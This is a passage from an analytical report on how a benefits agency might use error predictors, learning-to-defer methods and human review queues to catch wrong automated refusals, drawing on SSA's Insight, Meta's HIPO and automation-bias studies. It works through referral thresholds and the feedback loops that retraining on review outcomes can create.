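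Laqueur and Copus define an error as a decision that most judges would think wrong. This definition solves the selective labels problem, because every case has a decision whether or not anyone appealed. For the same reason, they would train the model on first decisions even where different judges hear the appeals. They also see little risk in publishing the model, because someone with a weak case who gamed it would gain only a review and would probably lose again. Their article proposes this approach but does not report a trial of it.

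They defend the majority standard with Condorcet's jury theorem. If judges vote independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority is more likely to be right than any one judge. With 11 judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time.

When judges are usually wrong about a type of case, the same arithmetic makes a majority less accurate than a single judge. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time. A mistake that most judges make is also never an outlier. Suppose nine in ten judges misread a rule and refuse people who qualify. Each wrong refusal has a degree of error of 0.1, while the occasional correct approval has one of 0.9 and goes to the top of the list. Reviewers who share the misreading would then reverse that approval.

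Laqueur and Copus accept that a minority view can be right. They answer that appeal courts exist to enforce the consensus, and that the model would change along with judges' views if the court kept training it on recent decisions. This is a fair answer for contested questions of law, but not for facts, such as what somebody earned last month, because agreement among judges doesn't make an outdated record correct.

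The problem is worse for automated decisions. A computer system usually decides identical cases the same way, so a model trained on its decisions would reproduce them, and almost every refusal would have a degree of error near zero. The agency would need to train the model on decisions made by people, either from before it automated the work or from a sample of cases that staff decide without seeing the system's answer.

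This method would reveal type T if the staff asked each applicant for a recent payslip. They would then approve about 30% of the people in T and less than 8% of the others, so T would rank first. If they worked from the same file as the system, they would also refuse nearly everyone in T, and the method would miss it. The method is more promising for finding wrong inferences, because a caseworker with the same file would often notice, for example, that the system had mistaken two part-time jobs for two full-time ones.

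Some outliers will also be sound decisions. A judge may have heard convincing testimony that the model's data don't include, and a reviewer with the full record can see that.

### Insight, a check for known defects

The Appeals Council's work on coding judges' mistakes later helped the US Social Security Administration (SSA) build Insight, software that looks for such mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports that Insight checks written disability decisions for about 30 quality issues. The software extracts the findings from the text, adds data from the agency's case-processing system, and applies both hand-written rules and machine learning. For example, one check compares the age-related regulation cited in a decision with the claimant's date of birth.

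At the hearing level, judges and the staff who write their decisions can use Insight to check a draft before it goes out. Analysts at the Appeals Council use it on decisions that judges have already issued. Insight flags possible problems and links to the relevant policy, but it doesn't recommend an outcome.

The most detailed public evidence comes from an audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019), which describes an internal study of about 50,000 Appeals Council cases. Analysts who used Insight recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who did not, and their average processing time was 4.7 days shorter. Appeals judges and officers returned 12.6% of users' cases for quality problems, compared with 21.5% of non-users' cases.

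These figures are encouraging, but analysts could choose whether to use the software and did so only 55 to 60% of the time. More careful analysts may have been more likely to use it, which would account for some of the difference. A second internal study examined two types of flag and found that more than 86% of those flags were correct. That figure doesn't count the defects Insight missed. One respondent to the auditors' survey had found several legal errors in a decision where Insight had flagged none.

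Of the 302 people who answered the survey, 274 had used Insight. About 80% of these users considered the flags accurate, and 74% found them useful. At the Appeals Council, 75 users said that Insight made them faster and 15 said that it made them slower, but in the hearing offices, only seven said that it made them faster and 16 said that it made them slower. One user explained that most of the feedback arrived after the decision was complete, so acting on it meant rewriting part of the text.

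SSA had hoped that Insight would reduce the number of cases the Appeals Council sent back to judges. The auditors could not tell whether it had, because the agency had not tracked this. They recommended that SSA develop measures of success, decide whether to make Insight mandatory for the Council's analysts, and have its policy office check the flags, and SSA agreed. Three years later, Glaze and colleagues wrote that formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy and returned cases were still limited.

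SSA first required hearing offices to use the software for decisions that fully favoured the claimant, and planned to extend the requirement to unfavourable ones. The original requirement therefore did not help claimants whom a judge had wrongly refused.

It isn't clear whether staff still use Insight. The Social Security Administration (2024) listed it in a January 2024 inventory of its AI systems, and the federal data catalogue has an entry for *INSIGHT* that dates from March 2025 or earlier, but neither is evidence that staff use it in 2026.

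Insight can find a contradiction between a decision and the agency's records, but not a mistake that appears in both, so it would miss a refusal that correctly quotes an outdated wage record. But a defect check can start from a single reversal if the reviewer explains it well, while no statistical model could reliably learn the same check from one case. For example, once one appellant has shown that her wage record predates her current job, the agency can flag every refusal in which the applicant changed jobs after the date of the record.

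### Measuring how well a predictor works

Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a predictor that marked every refusal as correct would be 90% accurate at the benefits agency and find no errors. Calibration helps but is not essential. Glaze and colleagues describe another SSA model, which estimated the chance that a pending claim would end in an award, so that staff could handle likely awards first. It marked about 10% of cases as likely awards when the usual rate was 2.5 to 3%, but officials still found it useful for ordering the queue.

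The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. For an error predictor, it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong refusal scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. If the agency puts type T first and ranks all other refusals equally, the AUC is only 0.61. Yet referring those 10,000 cases catches three times as many errors as referring the same number at random.

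A model with a better AUC can do worse at this number of reviews. Suppose a broad model divides the refusals into two halves but can't distinguish between cases within each half. The riskier half contains 9,000 of the 10,000 errors. The table assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see.

| Order of review | AUC | Errors caught in 10,000 reviews | Errors caught in 50,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
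| Random | 0.50 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Type T first | 0.61 | 3,000 | 6,100 |
| Broad model | 0.72 | 1,800 | 9,000 |
| Perfect predictor | 1.00 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The broad model is better if the agency can carry out 50,000 reviews, but the simple rule is better at 10,000. The agency should therefore compare predictors at the number of reviews it expects to carry out. An AUC like Gartner's 0.889 does not measure how many errors a regulator would find in the first thousand cases.

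The errors in this comparison must be identified by audits, because past reversals can make a useless predictor look good. In the earlier example of two groups with equal error rates, people in group A appeal more often when they are wrongly refused. Suppose a predictor selects 10,000 refusals, all from group A. Its selection contains 1,000 wrong refusals, the same number as a random selection of that size. But 258 of the refusals it selected were reversed on appeal, compared with 178 in the random selection, so the predictor looks 45% better than chance.

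The audit also has to be large enough. A random audit of 2,000 refusals would include about 200 of type T and find errors in about 60 of them. The agency could then estimate that referring all of T would catch roughly 2,400 to 3,600 errors. If it drew half the audit from T instead, the range would narrow to about 2,700 to 3,300.

Finally, the agency should calculate the results separately for each group of people, especially the share of the group's wrong refusals that the predictor would refer and the share of its right refusals that would wait for an unnecessary review. Suppose groups A and B each have 5,000 wrong refusals, and 2,400 of the 3,000 errors in type T affect people in A. Referring T would then catch 48% of A's errors but only 12% of B's. The agency should therefore direct its next audit at group B, to find out what is causing the 4,400 errors that the rule misses. The gap doesn't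 make referring T unfair, because refusals of that type are wrong more often than others.

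## How many cases to refer and how people should review them

An error predictor can rank the agency's refusals, but the agency still has to decide how far down the list its reviewers should go. Each review costs money, and reviewers also make mistakes.

### The referral rule

For a given refusal, let:

- *m* be the chance that the system's decision is wrong, as the error predictor estimates it
- *h* be the chance that a reviewer would decide the same case wrongly
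- *L* be the cost of a wrong decision
- *c* be the cost of a review.

If nobody reviews the case, the expected cost is *m* × *L*. If somebody does, it is *h* × *L* + *c*. The agency should therefore refer the case when

(*m* − *h*) × *L* > *c*, which is the same as *m* > *h* + *c*/*L*

Suppose a wrong decision costs £2,000, a review costs £60, and reviewers are wrong 5% of the time. The threshold is then 5% + 3% = 8%. Type T, where 30% of refusals are wrong, is far above the threshold, while the remaining refusals, of which 7.8% are wrong, are just below it.

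| | Type T | All other refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Wrong decisions without review | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 500 | 4,500 |
| Value of the errors prevented | £5 million | £5 million |
| Cost of the reviews | £600,000 | £5.4 million |

Reviewing T prevents as many errors as reviewing all the other refusals, at a ninth of the cost. T would still be worth referring if reviewers were wrong 25% of the time. The result for the other refusals is much less secure, because if a review cost £50 instead of £60, the threshold would be 7.5% and all 90,000 would qualify. An agency this close to the threshold would do better to look for error-prone types among those refusals than to argue about their average error rate.

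The 5% also hides two kinds of mistake. Suppose reviewers correct a share *s* of wrong refusals and overturn a share *f* of right ones. The threshold becomes

*m* > (*f* + *c*/*L*) / (*s* + *f*)

With the appeal reviewers from the earlier example, who correct 80% of errors and overturn 10% of correct refusals, the threshold is about 14%, and T still qualifies. But if these people reviewed the other 90,000 refusals, they would correct 5,600 and wrongly approve 8,300, so the number of wrong decisions would rise from 7,000 to 9,700. If a wrong approval cost £500 to put right rather than £2,000, the threshold would fall to 6.7%, and reviewing every refusal would be worth the cost.

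Finally, *h* has to reflect how well reviewers do on the type of case in question. In T, reviewers without a payslip would do no better than the system, so *m* − *h* would be zero and the £600,000 would be wasted.

### When there are too few reviewers

The rule assumes that the agency can hire a reviewer whenever a review is worth £60. If the number of reviews is fixed, the agency should rank cases by *m* − *h* and work down the list. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for a system that may consult a person on at most a share β of cases. The best policy is to consult a person when their input reduces the expected loss by more than a cut-off, set so that no more than a share β of cases exceed it. If the agency has enough staff to review a tenth of refusals, the cut-off is the 90th percentile of the expected gain.

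Ranking cases by machine error alone can give a very different order. Suppose the agency finds two small types of case among its other refusals. In one, applicants work irregular hours and even experts disagree about their income. In the other, the system has mistaken two part-time jobs for full-time ones, a mistake a caseworker can spot in 15 minutes.

| Type of refusal | System wrong | Reviewer wrong | Errors prevented per 100 reviews | Time per review | Errors prevented per 100 hours |
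|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular hours | 40% | 35% | 5 | 1 hour | 5 |
| Type T | 30% | 5% | 25 | 1 hour | 25 |
| Two part-time jobs | 15% | 3% | 12 | 15 minutes | 48 |

The type with the most machine errors is the least useful one to refer. Because the agency is short of staff time, the part-time cases should come first, although each review of them prevents fewer errors than a review in T.

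### Learning to defer

The agency could estimate *m* and *h* separately and compare them, or it could use learning to defer, which trains a model to make the comparison. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes how to train two functions together: a classifier, which gives an answer, and a rejector, which chooses whether the classifier or the expert decides. If all mistakes are equally serious and there is no consultation cost, the best rejector follows the referral rule with *c* = 0, deferring whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best answer. The expert's side of the comparison can also include a consultation cost.

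A computer can't easily search for the best pair of functions directly, because a small change in the model usually leaves every yes-or-no choice as it was. Mozannar and Sontag therefore add "defer" to the classifier's list of possible answers and train it on a smoother loss:

loss = −log *P*(correct answer) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log *P*(defer)

On examples where the expert was wrong, this loss is the ordinary training loss, so the model has to learn the answer. Where the expert was right, deferring also lowers the loss. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the loss is consistent, meaning that a flexible enough model that minimises it will follow the best rule.

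For a refusal in T, with a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, such a model would give "defer" a probability of 49%, "refuse" 36% and "approve" 15%, so it would defer the case. It would also defer the other refusals, where "defer" gets 49% and "refuse" 47%, because it leaves out the cost of the reviewer's time. When that £60 is included, the model decides the other refusals itself.

Joint training helps most when the model is too simple to learn everything. In an example by Mozannar and Sontag, the data contain two groups, and the expert always judges the larger one correctly. A simple classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and probably fits neither. If it is trained together with the rejector, the rejector can refer the larger group to the expert, and the classifier only has to fit the smaller one.

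An agency that doesn't want to change its deciding system can't use this advantage, though it can still train the deferral part. It may also lack the necessary data. The method learns from cases labeled with both the right answer and the expert's decision, but an appeal supplies only a ruling. If the agency used that ruling for both labels, its reviewers would appear never to make a mistake, and the model would defer far too much. The agency would need audited cases that two people had judged independently.

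A more basic limit is that learning to defer picks either the machine or the person, and sometimes each has only half the information the decision requires. Pugnana and colleagues give an example with four possible answers, in which the machine sees one yes-or-no fact, the expert sees another, and the answer depends on both. Each alone is right half the time, and no way of choosing between them does better. A model given both facts is always right.

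Their alternative, learning to ask, uses one model for ordinary cases and a second that also uses whatever the person supplies. It outperformed learning to defer in their experiments when people supplied more than a verdict. For type T it may also take less work, because the system's rules are sound and only the wage is out of date. A member of staff could obtain a payslip, enter the current wage and let the system decide again.

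*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) trains a policy to choose both the expert and the information that the expert receives. Experts and information sources each have a fee, and the policy has to choose before it sees the information. A source is worth buying for a particular expert if it reduces the expected loss by more than its fee.

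Suppose a caseworker's time costs £40 and obtaining a payslip costs £20. In T, a caseworker's review is worth nothing without the payslip, but with it the review prevents an expected loss of £500 for £60. In the part-time cases, the payslip might add nothing because the file already contains the answer.

The agency will not have payslips for most of its past cases. Montreuil and colleagues allow for this by training on records that each show only some of the sources. In tests on two datasets, this usually did better than training on records that show all the sources, when both had the same budget for buying information.

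### Queues and delayed answers

The cost of a review depends on how many cases are already waiting, but these methods treat it as fixed. Suppose the agency's reviewers can handle 40 cases a working day, or 10,000 a year, and each day of delay costs £5 per case. With 400 cases in the queue, a new one waits ten days, which adds £50 to the cost of its review and raises the threshold from 8% to 10.5%. With about 3,500 in the queue, the threshold reaches 30%, and even T is no longer worth referring.

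Capacity of exactly 10,000 reviews would also be too little for 10,000 referrals, because cases arrive unevenly and reviewers can't use spare time from a quiet day on a busy one. In a standard queueing model with one reviewer and random arrivals, an average of nine cases are waiting or under review if the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, and 99 if the reviewer is busy 99% of the time.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) was among the first papers to put a queue into learning to defer. It cites figures from Facebook for spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. In its model, the machine has access only to a post's type, while a human reviewer sees how harmful the post really is. The machine first decides whether to keep or remove the post, then whether to add it to the review queue. The flow of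 posts and the number of reviewers vary over time.

They argue that platforms usually send a post to review if its average expected harm falls between two fixed thresholds. They say that these thresholds don't account for the queue, and that closeness to the borderline is a poor guide to the value of a review. Suppose every post of one type is very slightly harmful. The type is borderline, but the machine can remove all of these posts without making a mistake. In another type, 90% of posts are harmless and 10% are very harmful. On average they may look safe to keep, but a reviewer could find the dangerous ones.

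The BACID algorithm estimates how much harm the machine's best guess about a post would do over the time people are likely to view it. It sends the post to review if that harm, after weighting, exceeds the number of posts of the same type already waiting. Reviewers then take a post from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how long such posts take to review.

Lykouris and Weng measure regret, the average extra loss compared with a benchmark with the same capacity limits. BACID's regret grows no faster than the square root of the longest time a post stays in view, while regret can grow in direct proportion to that time if a platform relies only on machines or only on people. In their simulations, BACID also did substantially better than rules that ignored congestion.

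The machine must also estimate how harmful each type of post is, using only posts that people have reviewed. A common remedy is to overstate the value of reviewing an unfamiliar type, so that more of its posts reach a person. Lykouris and Weng show that this isn't enough, because it ignores how a label can improve later decisions. The learning version of their method therefore adds a second queue, which gives priority to posts whose labels would most improve the machine's estimates. This queue holds only one post at a time, so that it can't take up all of the reviewers' time.

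*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) applies similar ideas to a language model that answers questions, with experts as backup. Each answer comes with a confidence level, such as how many of 20 attempts agree. The system either accepts the answer or sends the question to a queue for expert review. It is penalized for each wrong answer, each expert review, and each period that a question waits.

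One paper proves that the best policy compares the expected cost of an error with the marginal cost of deferring the case to a person, which includes the added delay for cases behind it in the queue. As the queue grows, the system defers only its less reliable answers.

At first nobody knows how reliable each confidence level is, and the system gets no label for an answer it accepts. If it used its current best estimate of accuracy, a few lucky answers could lead it to accept a level too soon. It would then stop deferring those cases and get no labels to correct the mistake. The proposed algorithm, KL-PBD, instead uses a cautious lower estimate, so it defers unfamiliar levels more readily while still taking the queue into account. The estimate rises as experts return their answers. The algorithm's total regret grows with the logarithm of the number of questions if each level's accuracy is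 clearly above or below the threshold, and with roughly the square root of that number in the worst case. Saketos and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better.

Simulated tests of the method used small Qwen language models' answers to questions from two mathematics datasets and one dataset of medical exam questions. On the medical questions, agreement between attempts was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Even when all 20 attempts agreed, the better of the two main models was right only 79% of the time. A policy that took the agreement score at face value had 20 to 65 times the regret of a variant of KL-PBD.

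Neither paper tests its model in a live trial, and both assume that the human is always right. The second assumption matters more for an agency, because tired or hurried reviewers make more mistakes, so a long queue raises *h* as well as the cost of waiting.

Thresholds that change with the length of the queue may also be unfair, because two people with the same outdated wage record could be treated differently if one applied in a busy month. An agency might accept that for small differences in risk. For a type as error-prone as T, it would be better to bring in extra staff, or at least to automatically write to applicants asking for a payslip.

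### Meta's queue of probable mistakes

Meta has run a large ranking system of this kind, the High-Impact False Positive Override (HIPO), which finds posts that Meta may have removed by mistake and queues them for another review. According to the Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022), HIPO ranks posts by four main factors: the probability of a mistake, the number of views the post might attract, the sensitivity of the topic, and who posted it. The first corresponds to *m* in the referral rule, and the other three are rough measures of *L*. None of these factors measures how likely the next reviewer is to get the case right.

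The decision also confirms that a queued post can go unreviewed for lack of staff. In January 2022, a large Urdu-language newspaper in India reported on Facebook that a Taliban spokesman had announced that schools for girls would reopen. A reviewer removed the post for praising a terrorist organisation, and Meta restricted the page administrator's account. The newspaper appealed, and a second reviewer upheld the removal.

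The post then entered the HIPO queue, where nobody looked at it. About 230 million people speak Urdu, but Meta had fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers on HIPO at the time, and the post had a lower priority score than others in the queue. Meta restored the post in February, after the Board selected the case, because its rules allow news reporting about such groups.

The ranking may have worked as Meta intended. Only about 300 people had seen the post, so a forecast of future views would probably have been low. But if enough higher-scoring posts keep arriving, the low-scoring ones never reach the front of the queue. An agency can prevent this by raising a case's priority as it waits, or by reserving some reviews for cases further down the list.

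More staff might not have corrected the mistake, though. Two Urdu-speaking reviewers had already made it, and a third with the same instructions could easily have made it too. Meta couldn't explain their decisions, because its moderators record only which rule a post broke. Meta replied in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post from a News Outlet* that asking reviewers why they consider a post acceptable would take significant extra time and reduce the number of posts people can review. Those are real drawbacks, but the Appeals Council relies on recorded reasons to tell one judge's mistakes from an unclear rule.

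HIPO also acts only after the removal. Meta had a separate arrangement for posts from certain listed accounts, including some news outlets. If a reviewer found that such a post broke the rules, the post stayed online until two more teams agreed. This is much closer to referral, except that Meta selected cases by who had posted rather than by how likely the decision was to be wrong. The newspaper's page had once been part of the wider programme, but an update had taken it out by the time of the removal.

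The Oversight Board asked Meta to review the ranking and to assign more people to HIPO in every language. By June 2023 Meta was still assessing both requests. It was running tests in nine languages, including Urdu, and planned a central system to share reviewers among its tools for preventing mistakes. In a later summary decision, the Board noted that Meta had reported progress on the ranking.

### What reviewers do with a machine's answer

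The referral rule depends heavily on *h*, which depends partly on what reviewers see. If they see the machine's answer and tend to accept it without enough checking, a habit known as automation bias, they will repeat its mistakes.

In the hotline study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, experienced screeners followed a risk-scoring tool less often when its score was wrong. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the tool in August 2016 to help screeners decide which calls to investigate. It showed a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, it also marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, though a supervisor could still waive it. A technical fault then caused the tool to calculate some scores from wrong inputs.

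De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores in data covering 11,802 referrals and compared them with those the screeners had seen. Screeners chose to investigate 66% of the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those that it had marked by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Their extra caution seems to have been justified, since more than half of the investigated cases whose score was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

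The staff had three advantages: they had heard the call, could open the original records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. The tool showed a score without its inputs, which may also have encouraged them to look for themselves. The study was retrospective, so it can't show which of these mattered most. The 57% figure also doesn't mean that screeners followed the tool in all of those cases, since many may have needed an investigation anyway.

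Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested the effect of when people see an AI's verdict. They gave 150 people in Spain three fictional criminal cases, each with witness statements and a verdict from a supposed AI system. In the third case, the verdict contradicted the statements. One group judged each case before seeing the AI's verdict. The other saw the verdict first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave a final judgment.

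| | Judged before seeing the AI | Judged after seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong (one case) | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Right in both cases when the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |

So the AI's answer helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong. The first group then saw the wrong verdict too and could confirm or change it. Only 43.2% of their final answers were right, compared with 34.2% when the other group did the same, a difference that could be due to chance. Just 25 of the 150 people fully accepted the AI's mistake, but 67 ended up at "medium" probability of guilt, which was also wrong.

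In a second experiment, 260 people rated defendants' guilt from 0 to 100 across nine cases. When the AI wrongly suggested guilt, the average rating was 18 among people who hadn't yet seen its verdict and 28 among those who had.

All these participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Agudo and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments in which people who committed to their own answer first did better even after seeing the machine's output. So the evidence that people judge better without seeing a wrong answer is stronger than the evidence on what happens when they see it later.

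*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* reports a more favourable result. After an 80-minute training session, 66 law students each reviewed 12 debt cases with or without a language-model assistant. For every legal requirement, the assistant recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and linked to the exact passages in the court file. With the assistant, students' average accuracy per requirement was about 5.3 percentage points higher, and they took 25.9% less time.

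Students with the assistant still accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without it got right, but they caught most of its mistakes. The links probably helped, because checking a quoted date is faster than searching 55 pages for it.

Students without the assistant rejected 8 of 11 cases with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, and the assistant raised that to only 9. The earlier audit found that the court had rejected none of six such cases. Court staff spend about four minutes on a case, while the students had up to ten minutes and a checklist. Time and a checklist may have mattered more than the AI, but the evidence is weak because the groups reviewed different sets of cases and the numbers are tiny. The drawback was that the unassisted students also wrongly rejected 18% of the cases without such a defect, compared with 9% when students had the assistant.

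### What to show reviewers and how long to give them

Reviewers should decide referred cases without seeing the machine's answer, because it is least helpful in these cases. It is right in 90% of the agency's refusals as a whole, but in only 70% of those in T. Once the reviewer has decided, software can compare the two answers, and a second person can look at any disagreement without knowing which answer came from the machine.

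If the agency refers only refusals, however, reviewers will know the system's decision even when it is hidden from them. The agency could mix in some provisional approvals, perhaps one for every four refusals. In T, that would add 2,500 reviews a year, costing £150,000, but it would also reveal wrong approvals, which appeals almost never do.

Reviewers need to know why a case was referred to them, in a form they can check. A warning such as "This decision has a 30% chance of being wrong" is another machine verdict and gives them nothing to check. A reason such as "The wage record is older than the applicant's current job" gives them something specific to check without settling the answer. The assistant for default judgments works in a similar way. However, reviewers who see this reason may check only the wage record. To avoid this, they could go through the file with a general checklist before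 opening the specific reason, though none of these studies tested that order.

Reviewers also need the original records, as the screeners in Allegheny County had, and time to obtain new ones. The agency can use the referral rule to decide how much to spend on that time. If each error costs £2,000, spending an extra £40 to telephone an employer is worthwhile if it lowers the reviewer's error rate by more than two percentage points. In T, reviewers are wrong about 30% of the time without a payslip and 5% of the time with one, so obtaining the payslip is worthwhile if it costs less than £500 per case.

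A daily target for closed cases discourages reviewers from waiting for missing documents, because it rewards them for deciding on the file they already have. The agency could not count the time a case spends waiting for a document, and set a deadline after which somebody asks the employer instead.

The agency has to measure *h* to find out whether any of this works. It can give reviewers some cases with known answers, or have a second person decide a sample blind. A simpler check is to track how often reviewers change the outcome. Accurate reviewers should change about 30% of decisions in T, so a very different rate is a warning sign. Catalan officials use software called RisCanvi to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the people it classed as high risk reoffended. If the agency's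 reviewers changed only 3% of the refusals in T, at least nine in ten of the wrong ones would still take effect.

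## How referral changes the data the system learns from

The calculations so far use data from before the agency referred any cases. Once referral starts, it affects who is refused, who appeals and what reviewers record. The agency will later retrain its error predictor on those records. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops by the part of the system that a decision changes. Its five types covered all the examples in the 24 papers the team reviewed. The paper discusses loans, college admissions, policing and online recommendations but not appeals, so the last column of the table is an inference.

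| Type of loop | What a decision changes | Their example | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who takes part | Groups with low admission rates stop applying to a college | People who expect to lose stop appealing or applying |
| Individual | The person's real circumstances | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions | A refused applicant falls into debt |
| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | Repaying a loan raises a credit score | A reviewer obtains a payslip and corrects the wage record |
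| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A bank sees repayment only from people it lent to | The groups that appeal most supply most of the known errors |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | A higher interest rate makes a default more likely | A reviewer sees the system's refusal and confirms it |

Some loops are useful. In one of their simulations, a recommender system at first underestimated one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each recommendation produced a new, accurate observation, and the bias eventually disappeared. The corrected wage record in the table works the same way, because the applicant's next claim starts from the right figure. The four loops below do more harm.

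### Referral removes the evidence that justified it

In year one, the agency refers no cases. The system refuses 10,000 people in type T, 3,000 of them wrongly, and appeals reverse 494 of these refusals. In year two, the agency refers every case in T to reviewers. Reviewers who obtain a payslip are wrong 5% of the time, so only 150 people who qualify still get a refusal. No automated refusal in T takes effect, so nobody can appeal against one.

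If the agency then retrains its error predictor only on data from year two, the data contain no sign that the system makes mistakes in T. The predictor rates T as safe, and the system decides these cases by itself again in year three.

| Year | Who decides cases in T | Wrong refusals that take effect | Reversals of automated refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system | 3,000 | 494 |
| 2 | Reviewers | 150 | 0 |
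| 3 | The system | 3,000 | 494 |

People can still appeal against a reviewer's refusal, but counting those appeals would not help, because it would make T look safer than everything else. About 37 of the 6,800 refusals that reviewers issue in T would end in a reversal, or 0.5%, compared with 1.4% of the refusals outside T.

If the agency leaves referred cases out of the training data, the result is a model loop, and the predictor has no recent information about T. If the agency files them as "not reversed", the result is an outcome loop, because referral has changed the label itself. The second practice is worse because it trains the predictor on 10,000 apparently correct refusals.

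More referral leads to fewer reversals, which lead to less referral. Engineers would call this a balancing loop, and Pagan and colleagues point out that such loops don't guarantee stability. An agency that retrained every year on only the latest year's data would alternate between more and less referral, with 3,000 wrong refusals in T every second year.

A sign of the loop is that reversals in a referred type fall almost to zero although nobody has fixed the cause of the errors. The agency can test for the loop by comparing the system's provisional refusals with the reviewers' rulings. In T, reviewers would change about 3,200 of the 10,000 refusals, or 32%. If somebody had repaired the wage records and refusals in T had become as reliable as others, reviewers would change about 12%.

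This test requires the agency to run the system on every referred case and store its unissued decision beside the human one. The extra cost is small, and the agency gets 3,200 examples of disagreement instead of 494 reversals. The disagreements are less reliable, since about 11% would be reviewers' mistakes, compared with 3% of the reversals. When engineers update the system, they can also run the new version on the stored inputs to see whether it still makes the old errors.

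Keeping old reversals in the training data also helps, as long as the agency doesn't mix them with referred cases marked "not reversed". After three years of referral, the mixture would contain 494 reversals among 40,000 cases in T, or 1.2%, which is already below the rate for other refusals.

If the agency repairs the wage records but keeps training on the reversals from year one, it will go on paying £600,000 a year to review T when most of those reviews no longer find an error. The agency can tell when to stop using those reversals by tracking how often reviewers change the system's decisions.

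### Groups that appeal more get more attention

In the earlier example, groups A and B each have 5,000 wrong refusals, but people in A appeal more often, so reversals point to 1,290 errors in A and 490 in B. Suppose the agency can review 10,000 refusals and takes them all from A, the group with the higher score. If reviewers recognise every error in those cases, they find 1,000. The other 40,000 refusals in A lead to about 1,030 reversals, while B again has 490.

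A now has about 2,030 known errors, more than four times as many as B, up from 2.6 times. The new data seem to confirm that A needed the reviews, even though more wrong refusals still take effect in B (5,000) than in A (4,000).

This model loop resembles the one in predictive policing, where software records crime only in the neighbourhoods that officers patrol. Distributing reviews in proportion to known errors would stop the gap from growing but would not close it. Group A would get about 71% of the reviews every year, although the right share would be half.

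One warning sign of the loop is that known errors in a group keep rising while errors found per review do not. In group A, reviewers find an error in 10% of cases, which is no better than picking refusals at random. The agency can test for the loop by reviewing the same number of randomly drawn refusals from each group. With 1,000 from each, it would expect both estimated error rates to fall between 8% and 12%, so their ratio would be far from the one in the reversal data.

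At £60 a review, this audit costs £120,000 a year. If the reviews happen before the refusals take effect, they also prevent about 100 wrong decisions, worth £200,000, even if reviewers are wrong 5% of the time. But the cost grows with the number of groups. Auditing ten groups this thoroughly would cost as much as referring all of T, so an agency may have to audit small groups in rotation and accept older figures for some of them.

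### Reviewers confirm the machine's errors

Some reviewers accept a machine's answer without enough checking. Suppose the reviewers who handle T see the provisional refusal and change only 300 of the 10,000, all correctly. The other 2,700 wrong refusals take effect and enter the training data as decisions that a person has confirmed. An error predictor trained on these rulings would estimate T's error rate at 3%. That is well below the 8% threshold for referral, so the agency would stop referring T.

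This is an outcome loop. Pagan and colleagues simulated one in which recommending an item made a user more likely to click on it, and not recommending it made a click less likely. The system learned to predict the clicks, but its estimates of what users actually liked became wrong by about 0.2 in either direction and stayed wrong. In T, the predictor would likewise get better at forecasting what reviewers write down, and the agency could mistake this for accuracy.

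Storing the unissued decisions doesn't reveal this problem, because the records would show 97% agreement between the reviewers and the system, and a system that had really improved would produce similar figures. Appeals against the reviewers' own refusals are more informative. If reviewers in T did their job well, about 37 of those appeals would succeed in a year, but if they changed only 300 refusals, about 446 would.

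A blind second review gives a faster answer. The agency draws 200 refusals that reviewers upheld and has other people decide them without seeing the system's decision or the first ruling. Assuming the second reviewers are wrong 5% of the time, they should disagree with about 14 of the rulings if the first reviewers were careful, and about 60 if the first reviewers mostly followed the system. The check costs £12,000 and causes some delay if the agency holds the refusals until it is finished. It works only if the second reviewers obtain payslips.

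The agency could also hide the provisional refusal from a randomly chosen half of the reviewers and compare how often each half rules differently from it. A large gap would show that seeing the refusal affects reviewers' rulings.

An outcome loop forms only if someone reuses the recorded outcomes. An agency can therefore break this one by training the system only on blind rulings and using the other rulings only to settle their own cases. This removes most of the training labels, but a few hundred independent rulings are more useful than 10,000 that mostly copy the system.

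### People stop appealing or applying

Suppose people in group B hear that appeals are slow and seldom succeed, and the share of wrong refusals they appeal falls from 10% to 5%. Reversals in B drop from 490 to 290 a year. This 41% drop makes the system look more accurate, although it is as inaccurate as before.

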